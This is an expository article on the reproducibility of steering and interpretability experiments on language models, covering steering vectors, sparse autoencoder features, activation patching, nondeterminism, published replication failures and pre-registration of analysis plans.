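# Reproducibility of Steering and Interpretability Experiments on Language Models: Pre-registration, Raw Records and Discrepancy Audits

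## What a steering or interpretability experiment is, and what it means to reproduce one

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues, one small piece at a time. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, which no programmer wrote and nobody can read like code. Researchers therefore run experiments to find out why a model behaves as it does. Interpretability experiments try to establish what the numbers inside a running model represent or compute. Steering experiments change some of those numbers mid-run and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

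The model studied in such an experiment is a file, and where the developer has published it, anyone can download an identical copy, which psychologists can't do with volunteers. Reproducing the experiment is still harder than it sounds, because researchers make many choices in getting from that file to a percentage in a paper, and two careful teams can differ on any of them.

### Activations and steering vectors

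A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called the activation at that layer and token position. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

Such a list is also a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Steering works to the extent that concepts correspond to directions in this space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evidence supports this for some concepts, but that in at least some models, not every concept corresponds to a direction. If some direction corresponds to agreeing with the user, pushing activations along it should make the model agree with the user more.

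Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave the recipe that much later work follows. Suppose the target is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Take a question in which a user states an opinion and offers two answers, A and B, one of which flatters that opinion. Write the question out twice, once ending in the letter of the sycophantic answer and once ending in the other letter. Run the model on both versions, record the activation at one chosen layer at the answer letter, and subtract the second from the first. Then do the same for hundreds of questions and average the differences:

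$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{syc}} - a_i^{\text{hon}}\right)$$

The averaging matters because whatever is peculiar to one question tends to cancel out. (An older method used a single pair of prompts, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) recounts.) Many researchers then normalise the result, dividing $d$ by its own length to get a vector $v$ of length 1. To steer, they add a multiple of $v$ to the activation $h$ while the model writes its answer:

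$$h' = h + c\,v$$

The coefficient $c$ is the dose. A positive dose pushes towards sycophancy and a negative one away from it.

Consider an activation with three numbers instead of several thousand. If $d = (3, 0, -4)$, its length is 5 and $v = (0.6, 0, -0.8)$. A dose of −5 changes the activation $(1, 2, 3)$ to $(-2, 2, 7)$, which the later layers then process. Steering can visibly change the text a model writes. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added the sycophancy vector and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted it.

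The recipe leaves some details open, so experiments that all go by the name of contrastive activation addition differ in which activations they read and where they add the vector. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) averages the activations over all the tokens of a written-out answer. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reads the second-to-last token and builds each pair to end in the same answer token. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the prompt, whereas Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, add it only at the last position.

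Doses are not comparable either. Panickssery and colleagues use multipliers of around 1 or 2 on an unnormalised vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper on sycophancy, uses a normalised vector, with doses of 2,000 on Google's Gemma 2 27B and 200 on Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. The Qwen dose is lower because its activations at the chosen layer are smaller. To repeat an experiment, a reader needs to know the length of $v$ as well as the dose.

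### Features, circuits and patching

Unlike a steering vector, which starts from a concept the researcher picked, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the model's activations. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. The directions used for a given activation are its active features. Researchers label a feature, for example "refusal", by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and they can also steer with its direction. The rewriting loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features that, when inserted into GPT-4, reduced its text prediction to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The dictionary also depends on its training text. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests,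 while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one. A claim about "the model's features" therefore depends on both the model and the particular dictionary, and anyone checking it needs both.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads (units that move information between token positions), and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a subgraph hypothesized to carry out one behaviour. Researchers test the hypothesis by comparing the circuit with the whole model, using a dataset and metric they choose. They should also check that removing any single component makes the match worse, since otherwise the circuit includes components it doesn't need.

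The usual tool for finding circuits is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in the first run, and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in the second. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information that separates the two cases. In practice, researchers repeat this across many layers, positions and prompt pairs, and score each swap by how far it shifts a metric, often the difference between two tokens' logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities).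 *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of the second prompt can change the result.

### One number, followed backwards

Suppose a table in a paper reports that steering cut sycophantic answers from 60% to 35%, with each figure based on 200 test questions. The unsteered model then gave 120 sycophantic answers and the steered model 70. The 60% baseline is realistic, since Kelkar and colleagues measured 59.7% for Gemma, although their vectors reduced it by only about 9 points.

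The percentage in a results table depends on which answers are counted. Suppose 70 of 200 steered answers are sycophantic, or 35%, and 20 of the others are gibberish. If the first analyst counted the gibberish as "not sycophantic" and a second analyst drops it, the figure becomes 70 out of 180, or 39%.

The numbers in the table depend on how an experiment scores sycophancy, which has no single definition. Kelkar and colleagues give the model two options and compare the logits of the two answer letters. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) measures the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons for wrong ones after the user objects. The choice of score can also change which method does best within one experiment. Kelkar and colleagues compared a purpose-built sycophancy vector with ready-made persona vectors. On Qwen, the Devil's Advocate vector produced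 a larger average drop in the logit difference (2.27 against 1.97), but the purpose-built vector flipped more answers (20.9 percentage points against 16.6).

Free-text answers need a person or a model to score them, and in current work the scorer is often an LLM judge, a second language model with scoring instructions. Its version, instructions and randomness all affect the result. The choice of scorer mattered in a small test by Kelkar and colleagues, who asked steered Qwen about 16 true or false factual claims. They first scored the replies by keywords, which gave the purpose-built vector 9 out of 16. When an AI grader reread the same saved replies and checked whether the correct fact was there, the score was 16 out of 16. The keyword scorer had classified a reply that plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. A single AI reviewer did the regrading and could see which condition each reply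 came from, so its scores are not a gold standard, but its reading of that example is clearly the better one.

The judge reads rollouts, the recorded outputs of the model. If the model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, every run gives different text. Researchers often use greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most probable token, but the text can still vary between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and different graphics processors (GPUs) add in different orders. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one point at which two runs split. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. After the split, the rest of the text can differ too, because each token depends on the ones before it. Across 12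 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. For two ordinary chat models, which write much shorter answers, it stayed below 2 points. The variation in a sycophancy test with short answers is probably closer to that of the chat models.

Even the prompt can differ between runs with identical settings. Software wraps each question in a chat template before the model sees it. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight had different prompts. The preprint reports up to 37.6% divergence between GPUs that came from the date alone but looked exactly like a hardware effect. The order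 of the options also matters. Gemma had a 93% bias towards option A in the Kelkar experiment, so the team showed every question in both orders.

The experiment also includes the vector, with its contrast pairs, layer, token position, normalisation, sign and strength, and the model file. Two downloads with nearly the same name may be different releases, the same release at different numerical precision, or a base model and its chat-trained version.

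### Three ways of getting a result again

Different fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" in contradictory ways. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, swapped its definitions of the two terms after finding that its usage was the reverse of other fields', according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results from studies that each collect their own data. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) divides replicability according to whether a second team changes only the implementation or the whole experimental design.

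In a language model experiment that stores 400 answers to 200 questions, "the same data" could mean the answers or the questions. It therefore helps to distinguish recomputation, reruns and replication. Recomputation means obtaining the reported numbers again from the same stored records. A rerun means running the same code on the same model again to produce new records. Replication means testing the same claim with a new implementation, new data or another model.

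Recomputation, reruns and replications also call for different standards of agreement. Recomputation should return exactly 120 and 70, but the results of a rerun with random sampling will vary. For a figure near 35% on 200 answers, the standard deviation from chance alone is up to about 3.4 points, so a second run at 38% does not suggest a problem. For a replication, the National Academies suggest asking how closely the results agree, since a simple pass or fail may not be appropriate.

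Any of the three can succeed while another fails. Recomputation might succeed because the stored scores give exactly 35%, while a rerun a year later fails, giving 44%, because the company that hosts the judge has updated it. In another case, the code still runs and returns 34%, but nobody can recompute the original 35% because the team saved no scores and only the first few hundred characters of each answer. (Kelkar and colleagues capped their saved factual replies at 500 characters, and 99 of the 144 hit the cap.) It is also possible that every rerun returns 35% because the code has a bug that adds the vector twice, and a team that writes its own code finds a drop to 52% instead. The reverse also happens when a new team with new questions sees a fall from 58% to 36%, but the original table turns out to contain a copying error. The new result then supports the claim even though the paper's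 table is wrong.

### A repeatable result can still mean something else

All three could succeed and the conclusion could still be false, because none of them tests validity, which is whether the experiment measured what the researchers think it measured. A steered model that seems more honest may just disagree with everything, including true statements. Kelkar and colleagues ran their 16 factual claims to rule that out. Any sufficiently strong steering vector might also have the same effect. They tried ten random vectors on Qwen at the same dose as the purpose-built vector, and these lowered the logit difference by 1.10 on average, more than half of the purpose-built vector's 1.97. A comparison vector of this kind is called a null direction. Without one, a reader cannot tell how much of the 25-point drop in the invented table is related to sycophancy.

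The vector may also encode something other than its label. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, and that subtraction keeps all these differences. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) raises the more specific concern that, because the standard method forces a different answer in each half of a pair, the vector may mix sycophancy with the model's representation of that answer. Circuit studies have the same problem. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies of one mechanism that reached contradictory conclusions. Rerunning either study's code would not have resolved the contradiction, but a third study found that both were partly right and that their methods were not comparable.

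Pre-registration is a dated record of the hypotheses, analysis and decision rules, made before anyone sees the relevant data. It is meant to catch cases where a team tries ten layers and six steering strengths, then presents the best combination as the plan. Raw records are the stored inputs, settings, outputs and scores behind each number. They are meant to catch a result, such as 35%, that nobody can trace back to the 70 answers behind it, including the people who reported it. A discrepancy audit systematically compares the paper with its records, code and registered plan. It is meant to catch mismatches between them when all of them exist.

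## How published findings change with the model, the settings and the measure

A steering method that works on one language model can have no effect on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The inventors of each method had tried it on only a handful of models. All three methods worked on some models and failed on many others.

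### The same method on other models

Chuang and colleagues designed one of these methods, DoLa, to make models more factual. It relies on the fact that researchers can convert the activation after any layer into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. DoLa compares the final probabilities $q_{\text{final}}$ with those at an earlier layer, $q_{\text{early}}$, and scores each plausible next token $x$ by how much its probability has grown in between:

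$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

If factual knowledge enters mainly in the later layers, true answers should gain more than plausible false ones.

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. On the original Llama 7B, from the only model family Chuang and colleagues had used, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32%, as first reported. Of nine other models, accuracy rose only on Pythia 6.9B, from 23% to 26%, while it stayed the same on five and fell on three, including a drop from 44% to 39% on Qwen 2 72B. These results used the best setting the team had found for each model. DoLa probably helped so rarely because, in the models the team examined, correct and incorrect answers jump in probability at the same late layer, so comparing that layer with an earlier one does little to show which answer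 is true.

Part of the original improvement also came from a calculation error. TruthfulQA has a second score, which is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers. Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised this score from 0.41 to 0.64 on Llama 7B, but they had added up DoLa's raw scores as if they were log-probabilities, so an answer's length affected its total. With proper probabilities the score was 0.52, about half the reported gain. Rerunning the original code would presumably have reproduced the 0.64 without revealing the error.

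Function vectors and task vectors, the other methods in the study, replace the examples in a prompt. A model given five pairs such as "France, Paris", followed by "Japan", will usually answer "Tokyo". Researchers make a function vector by averaging the output of each selected attention head over many such prompts and summing the averages. They then add the vector to the activations when the model processes "Japan" alone. A task vector is the whole activation at one layer, which they copy from a prompt with examples and paste over the activation for "Japan" alone.

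Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. The table shows the percentage of model and task combinations in which the vector recovered more than a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
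| Function vector, best of many settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Function vectors assume that a few attention heads carry the task. In GPT-J, one of the models the method's inventors studied, performance levels off after about ten heads. A team testing Mistral 7B v0.3 found that the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and that it kept improving up to 512, half of the heads in the model. The team examined the number of layers, the vocabulary size, the type of attention and several other design choices, but found no pattern that predicted where steering methods fail. Anyone who wants to use one of these methods on a new model therefore has to test it on that model.

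### Reversals behind the average

Results also vary from prompt to prompt within one model. In a peer-reviewed 2024 study, Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using 40 datasets, most of them about a single trait or behaviour. For each question, they measured how much the logit of the answer showing the behaviour rose relative to the other answer's as the steering strength increased. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

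An average can hide the questions on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a steering vector raises the logit difference by 2 on 70 questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 30. The average is a rise of 1.1, which looks like a success, although steering made the model less likely to show the behaviour on those 30 questions.

Some of the variation came from whether the target answer was labelled A or B, rather than from the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options in the training data so that the target answer was equally often A and B, but the vectors for some datasets still worked better when the target was A, and those for others when it was B. A replicator who presents the options differently may therefore get a different effect size without having made a mistake.

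Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better prompts would make steering more reliable. They built vectors from seven types of contrasting prompt, which differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. They tested the vectors on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B. All seven types moved the average in the intended direction, and none was clearly the best. On about a third of the questions, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

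The dataset mattered more than the prompt. The vector had a larger effect and fewer reversals when the activation differences from a behaviour's contrast pairs pointed in similar directions. If the differences scattered, their average was a poor guide to any one question. A researcher can check how similar the directions are before steering. Tan and colleagues also found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer on both of their models, which suggests that some behaviours are easier to steer than others. However, they tested only two chat models, and the large differences between models in *Steering off Course* were found with other methods.

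### Different vectors with similar effects

The seven prompt types in the experiment by Braun and colleagues gave similar behaviour but quite different vectors. Vectors are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so some of these pairs were nearly unrelated in direction.

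Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason to expect this. For small doses, the change in the output logits $o$ is roughly proportional to the dose:

$$o(h + c\,v) \approx o(h) + c\,J v$$

Here the matrix $J$ measures how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation $h$. If a direction $v_0$ has no effect on the output, then $J v_0 = 0$, and steering with $v + v_0$ gives the same result as steering with $v$. Suppose a model's output depends only on the first two of three numbers. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 5) then steer identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.27. No test of the output could show which is the real sycophancy direction.

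Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments don't settle whether large models have many directions that can be added to a steering vector without changing its effect. In their preprint, they steered a Llama model and a Qwen model on five traits, including formality and politeness, and then added random directions at right angles to the steering vector. This changed the trait scores by about 0.12 standard deviations on average for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which they count as negligible. But the added directions had length 1, while the steering vector was a raw average of activation differences and may have been far longer, in which case the addition hardly changed it. A further test on three sets of prompts also found differences of about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which is not negligible.

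In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added direction as long as the steering vector and compared the next-token logits. At that length, the added direction shifted the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering had, so it clearly affects the output. They still read the result as equivalence, because replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed the logits even more. But geometry alone would produce that gap, since replacing a vector removes one effect and adds another, whereas adding a direction only adds one. If all directions had about equal effects, the ratio of the change from adding to the change from replacing would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and the measured ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. The experiments therefore support the weaker conclusion that two vectors can get similar scores from a trait classifier while having different effects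 on the model's output.

A replicator can compare either the vector or the behaviour with the original. If the claim is that steering reduces sycophancy, the replicator should compare behaviour, and a vector at a wide angle to the original doesn't count as a failure. The comparison should cover more than the average score, since two vectors that match on one measure may reverse the model's answers to different questions or have different side effects. If the claim is that a particular direction represents sycophancy, matching behaviour isn't enough evidence, because other directions might produce the same behaviour.

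Comparing vectors also helps check the code. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples, with the same prompt type, had cosine similarities above 0.99. A replicator who follows the same method on the same model and gets 0.6 has probably used the wrong layer or token, although 0.6 is unremarkable if the prompts are of a different type.

### Replicating Anthropic's features on another model

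Anthropic reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that SAEs find interpretable features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and that these features can steer the model. Because outsiders have no access to Claude's activations, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the findings on Llama 3.1 8B. They used publicly available SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers. Each SAE has 32,768 features.

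The team reproduced the basic results. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, which ranged from quantum physics to cappuccino. Amplifying the feature with a coefficient of 2 made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. With a coefficient of −2, the model stopped naming coffee in a sentence about a Brazilian crop at a Swedish breakfast.

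Other features did not match their labels, which a language model had written. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff". It was active on "coffin", and when the team suppressed it, the model wrote about a funeral using the word "casket". Two features in other layers had the same label, but all three behaved differently.

Layer 18 alone has five coffee features with slightly different labels. The team wrote a list of ten words or phrases to suit each label and measured which features they activated. On the team's normalised scores, the intended feature was the most active for only two of the five lists. The labels are therefore not a reliable way to choose which of these features to steer with.

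The effect of steering also depended on the coefficient. At a coefficient of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's completion of "My favorite sport is" from baseball to soccer, and the model named tennis only at 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at 5 but tea at 6 and 8, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. Ronge and colleagues sampled these texts with some randomness but used one fixed seed, so each example is a single draw. Soccer may have been a likely second choice that any small disturbance would have produced. Repeating each coefficient with 50 seeds would show whether the tennis feature consistently produces soccer at lower coefficients than tennis.

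The steering strengths are also hard to compare with Anthropic's, which are multiples of a feature's maximum activation. Ronge and colleagues describe theirs in two ways. In the main text, the coefficient multiplies the feature's current output, which would leave an inactive feature at zero. In the appendix, it multiplies the feature's direction, which would affect any text. A replicator would have to check the code to see which they used.

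The replication provides little evidence of how common such failures are. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for problems and present examples, and their SAEs are far smaller than Anthropic's largest, which had about 34 million features. They argue that for safety-critical uses, even a few easily found failures are concerning. This is a reasonable warning against trusting untested labels, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's own features have the same faults.

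Training an SAE again may also return different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations with SAEs trained on 500 million, using four SAE designs and three language models. In the configurations they examined most closely, the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on 500 million tokens, with only a modest gap at 5 million.

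The team then paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize total similarity, and counted the pairs that met a strict standard. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features matched at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore do the same job with mostly different features.

More data helps, but it may not be enough to make two SAEs learn the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that they will if, among other conditions, only one set of features is optimal for the training objective. Nobody has established that this condition holds for language models. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, who found substantially different features in SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points, and by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction.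 Those features may not matter for reconstruction, but they do matter when a paper claims to have found, say, a feature for deception. A useful check is to train a second SAE from another random starting point and see whether the feature reappears.

### Two explanations of one mechanism

Disagreements persist even for networks small enough to study weight by weight. In the peer-reviewed paper *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group composition, which means combining two operations into one. On a 12-hour clock, for example, moving 7 hours and then 8 hours is the same as moving 3. Their main network learned to combine shuffles of five objects. There are 120 of these shuffles, and the network had to name the single shuffle with the same effect as the two it was given.

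They concluded that the network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and scores every possible answer by how well it matches the product. On the clock, the matrices are rotations by 30° per hour. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a possible answer $c$ gets the score

$$2\cos\big(30^\circ \times (a + b - c)\big)$$

For 7 and 8, the answer 3 gives an angle of 360° and the maximum score of 2, while the answer 4 gives an angle of 330° and a score of about 1.73.

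Chughtai and colleagues found that networks differing only in their random starting weights learned different matrices, and warned that interpreting a single network isn't enough to understand others trained on the same task. The evidence for their theory of how one network worked looked strong. Two types of matrix from the theory accounted for 84.8% of the variation in that network's logits, and the same two appeared in the weights that encode the inputs and outputs. The team could also extract the product matrix from the activations. Removing the parts of the network that the theory identified ruined performance, while removing the rest did no harm and often improved it.

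The paper is one of the two contradictory studies that Lan and colleagues describe. Stander and colleagues (2024) wrote the other, and Wu and colleagues wrote a third that reconciled them. An explanation can evidently pass several good tests while a rival explanation passes different ones. Lan and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument by Méloux and colleagues that several circuits may match the same behaviour equally well, much as several steering vectors may. To choose between two explanations, researchers need an experiment whose result should differ depending on which is correct, and they need to score both explanations in the same way.

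Lan and colleagues point out that changing the metric can reverse which component looks important. In the earlier patching example, a successful swap moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris". Suppose the logits before patching are 0 for "Paris", 2 for "Rome" and 4 for "the", and that patching component A raises "Paris" to 1 while patching component B lowers "Rome" to 0.

Component B matters twice as much as component A when measured by the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", which B improves by 2 and A by 1. But A matters far more when measured by the probability of "Paris", which A raises from 1.6% to 4.2%. B raises it only to 1.8%, because most of the probability remains on "the". Both calculations are correct, so if a paper reports only one of them, the component it names as more important depends on which one it chose.

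### How much luck can a search find?

Analyst freedom is the ability to choose layers, doses, metrics and exclusions after seeing the results. Trying many options and keeping the one with the best result is a problem, even if each choice is defensible on its own.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and a team tries 10 doses at each, which makes 320 settings. The team tests each setting on 100 prompts and counts how often the steered answer shows the target behaviour more strongly than the unsteered one. Suppose also that the vector does nothing, so the true rate is 50% at every setting. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of

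$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. If the noise is independent from one setting to the next, the best of 320 results will typically be about 2.9 standard deviations above the true rate:

$$50\% + 2.9 \times 5\% \approx 64\%$$

If a team tried only one setting, a useless vector would score 64% or more about once in 300 attempts, so the team could fairly call that score strong evidence. Across 320 settings, a useless vector is expected to score that high about once by chance.

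In practice the noise is correlated across settings, because the team would normally use the same prompts at every setting, and layer 15 behaves much like layer 16 at the same dose. If the 320 settings are equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the best result expected by luck falls to about 59%. Using more prompts also lowers it, to around 55% with 1,000 prompts per setting and independent noise.

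A fresh test set removes the problem. The team picks its favourite setting on the first 100 prompts, then runs only that setting on prompts it has not used before. The expected result goes back to 50%, whatever the correlations were. This works only if the team doesn't return to the search when it dislikes the result. Tan and colleagues took this approach, using separate validation data to choose a layer for each model and keeping those layers for the rest of their experiments.

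For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues instead tried eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, which makes 2,048 settings on a 32-layer model, and reported the best result on a test set of 50 word pairs. The 52% in the table is therefore probably higher than a user would get with settings chosen on other data. This bias favours the method, which makes its many failures more convincing, but it would have seriously weakened a claim that function vectors work well.

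### Telling real variation from selective reporting

When a published effect shrinks or vanishes in another team's tests, it can be unfair to suspect the first team of picking its best result, as the DoLa case shows. A second team reproduced the accuracy gain on Llama 7B exactly, which would be unlikely if the original number had been picked from noise. The method didn't extend to most other models. A calculation error inflated the second score. Nothing in the comparison suggests that Chuang and colleagues hid failures on other models.

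A finding may change on a new model because the models differ or because the original result was selected from many. Suppose one team reports 64% on model A and a second team gets 50% on model B. If the models really differ, rerunning the original setting on model A with 1,000 new prompts should again give about 64%. If the 64% was the highest of 320 results by luck, the rerun should give close to 50%. Testing only model B can't distinguish these explanations, so a replication on a new model is much more informative when it also tests the original model.

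Selective reporting can also occur when every reported number is correct. Ronge and colleagues worry that presentations of SAE results show the most interpretable features without making clear what proportion of features are less interpretable. Their own coffin and pigeon examples have the opposite bias, since they chose them to show failure. Drawing 200 features at random and reporting how many behave as their labels suggest would give an estimate of the proportion, which neither kind of example provides.

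Readers of a paper can't tell whether the team tried one setting or 320 to get a result of 64%, unless they can see a plan written beforehand or a complete record of the runs.

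## Pre-registration: what is fixed in advance, and how the timing is shown

If a team had pre-registered one layer and one dose in a dated record before testing, a reader would know that its 64% was not the best of 320 results. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* says researchers should also post the plan where others can find it and report every planned analysis. Otherwise a team could register ten hypotheses and publish only the two that worked.

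According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021), researchers may change a registered plan if the final paper states the changes and gives the reasons. The plan separates confirmatory analyses, which the researchers fixed beforehand, from exploratory ones, which they chose after looking at the data. Exploratory analyses can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it takes new data.

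People use the word "pre-registration" for plans that vary widely in strictness. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that it is often unclear whether the term includes peer review of the plan. At the looser end, *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) counts a prediction as pre-registered if it is in a file in the researchers' own repository, with a time and a hash, and states that no outside registry holds a copy.

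### Test sets, forecasts and pilots

A held-out test set helps guard against choosing a setting that scores well by chance, but it leaves researchers free to choose what to estimate. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give the example of predicting how often people will repost something on social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because so few posts do, while one that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A team could try both on its training data and publish the one that looks better, without misusing the test set.

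Hofman and colleagues therefore propose registering twice. Before training, researchers write down the question, the outcome, the metric and the baselines. Before testing, they describe the finished model, report any changes of plan, and state whether they have already looked at the test data. This suits steering well, since a team could register once before building the vector and again after choosing a layer and a dose. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form. Several had to be reminded to commit to one option instead of listing things they might try. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test result, three described steps that would reuse the test data.

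A forecast states what someone expects to happen, but it need not specify how the prediction will be tested. In 2023, a team studying a small neural network that moves a mouse through mazes finished its first round of experiments, then asked readers to post predictions before it released the results. It promised to publish whatever the results were. The network had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of the maze. Some questions were precise, such as how likely it was that editing activations could halve how often the mouse reached the cheese without cutting its visits to the corner by more than a quarter. Others asked what the team would conclude, such as whether the network contained two competing sub-policies, and left the team to decide what evidence would justify that conclusion. An exercise like this usefully shows how surprising a finding is, but it does little to restrict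 the analysis.

Researchers can also write a valid registration after a pilot study, as long as the test excludes the pilot data. If the team with the lucky 64% registered that setting and then tested it on the same 100 prompts, it would get 64% again. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of SAE features in Gemma, avoided this problem by using only data points reserved for the pilot to correct an error in its registered design. The record includes both versions of the plan.

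### What a steering registration has to fix

The standard form on AsPredicted, a registration website, covers the hypothesis, outcome measure, conditions, analysis, exclusions and sample size. For language research, Van Miltenburg and colleagues added questions about parameter settings and data splits. A registration for a steering experiment needs even more detail because the researchers also build the intervention. The table shows what a registration could contain for the invented experiment in which steering cut sycophantic answers from 60% to 35%.

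| What to fix | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights file, numerical precision, and chat template with a constant date |
| Data split | 300 contrast pairs to build the vector, 200 questions to choose settings, 200 others to test |
| Layer and dose | The combination with the largest drop on the choosing questions, among those that garble under 2% of answers; ties go to the lower layer |
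| Metric | Share of answers that endorse the user's wrong opinion, scored by a named version of an LLM judge with attached instructions |
| Exclusions | None; a garbled answer counts as sycophantic |
| Null directions | Vectors rebuilt from scrambled labels, at doses that disturb unrelated text as much as the real vector does |
| Number of draws | 999 null directions |
| Pass bar | A drop of at least 10 points, and a p-value below 0.01 against the null directions |
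| Stopping rule | One run over all 200 test questions; a restart only after a crash, keeping the partial output |
| Meaning of each outcome | Both bars met: support. Only the 10-point bar met: steering works, but an uninformative vector might do as well. Otherwise: no support |

A registration can give a rule for choosing the layer and dose instead of two numbers, as long as two people applying the rule to the same data would pick the same setting. The entry covers ties for this reason. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which describes four registered studies of the software around a language model, also sets out in advance how to handle code repairs. A repair that changes the requests, parsing, scoring or order of calls must start a new set of results, so that outputs from before and after it are not mixed.

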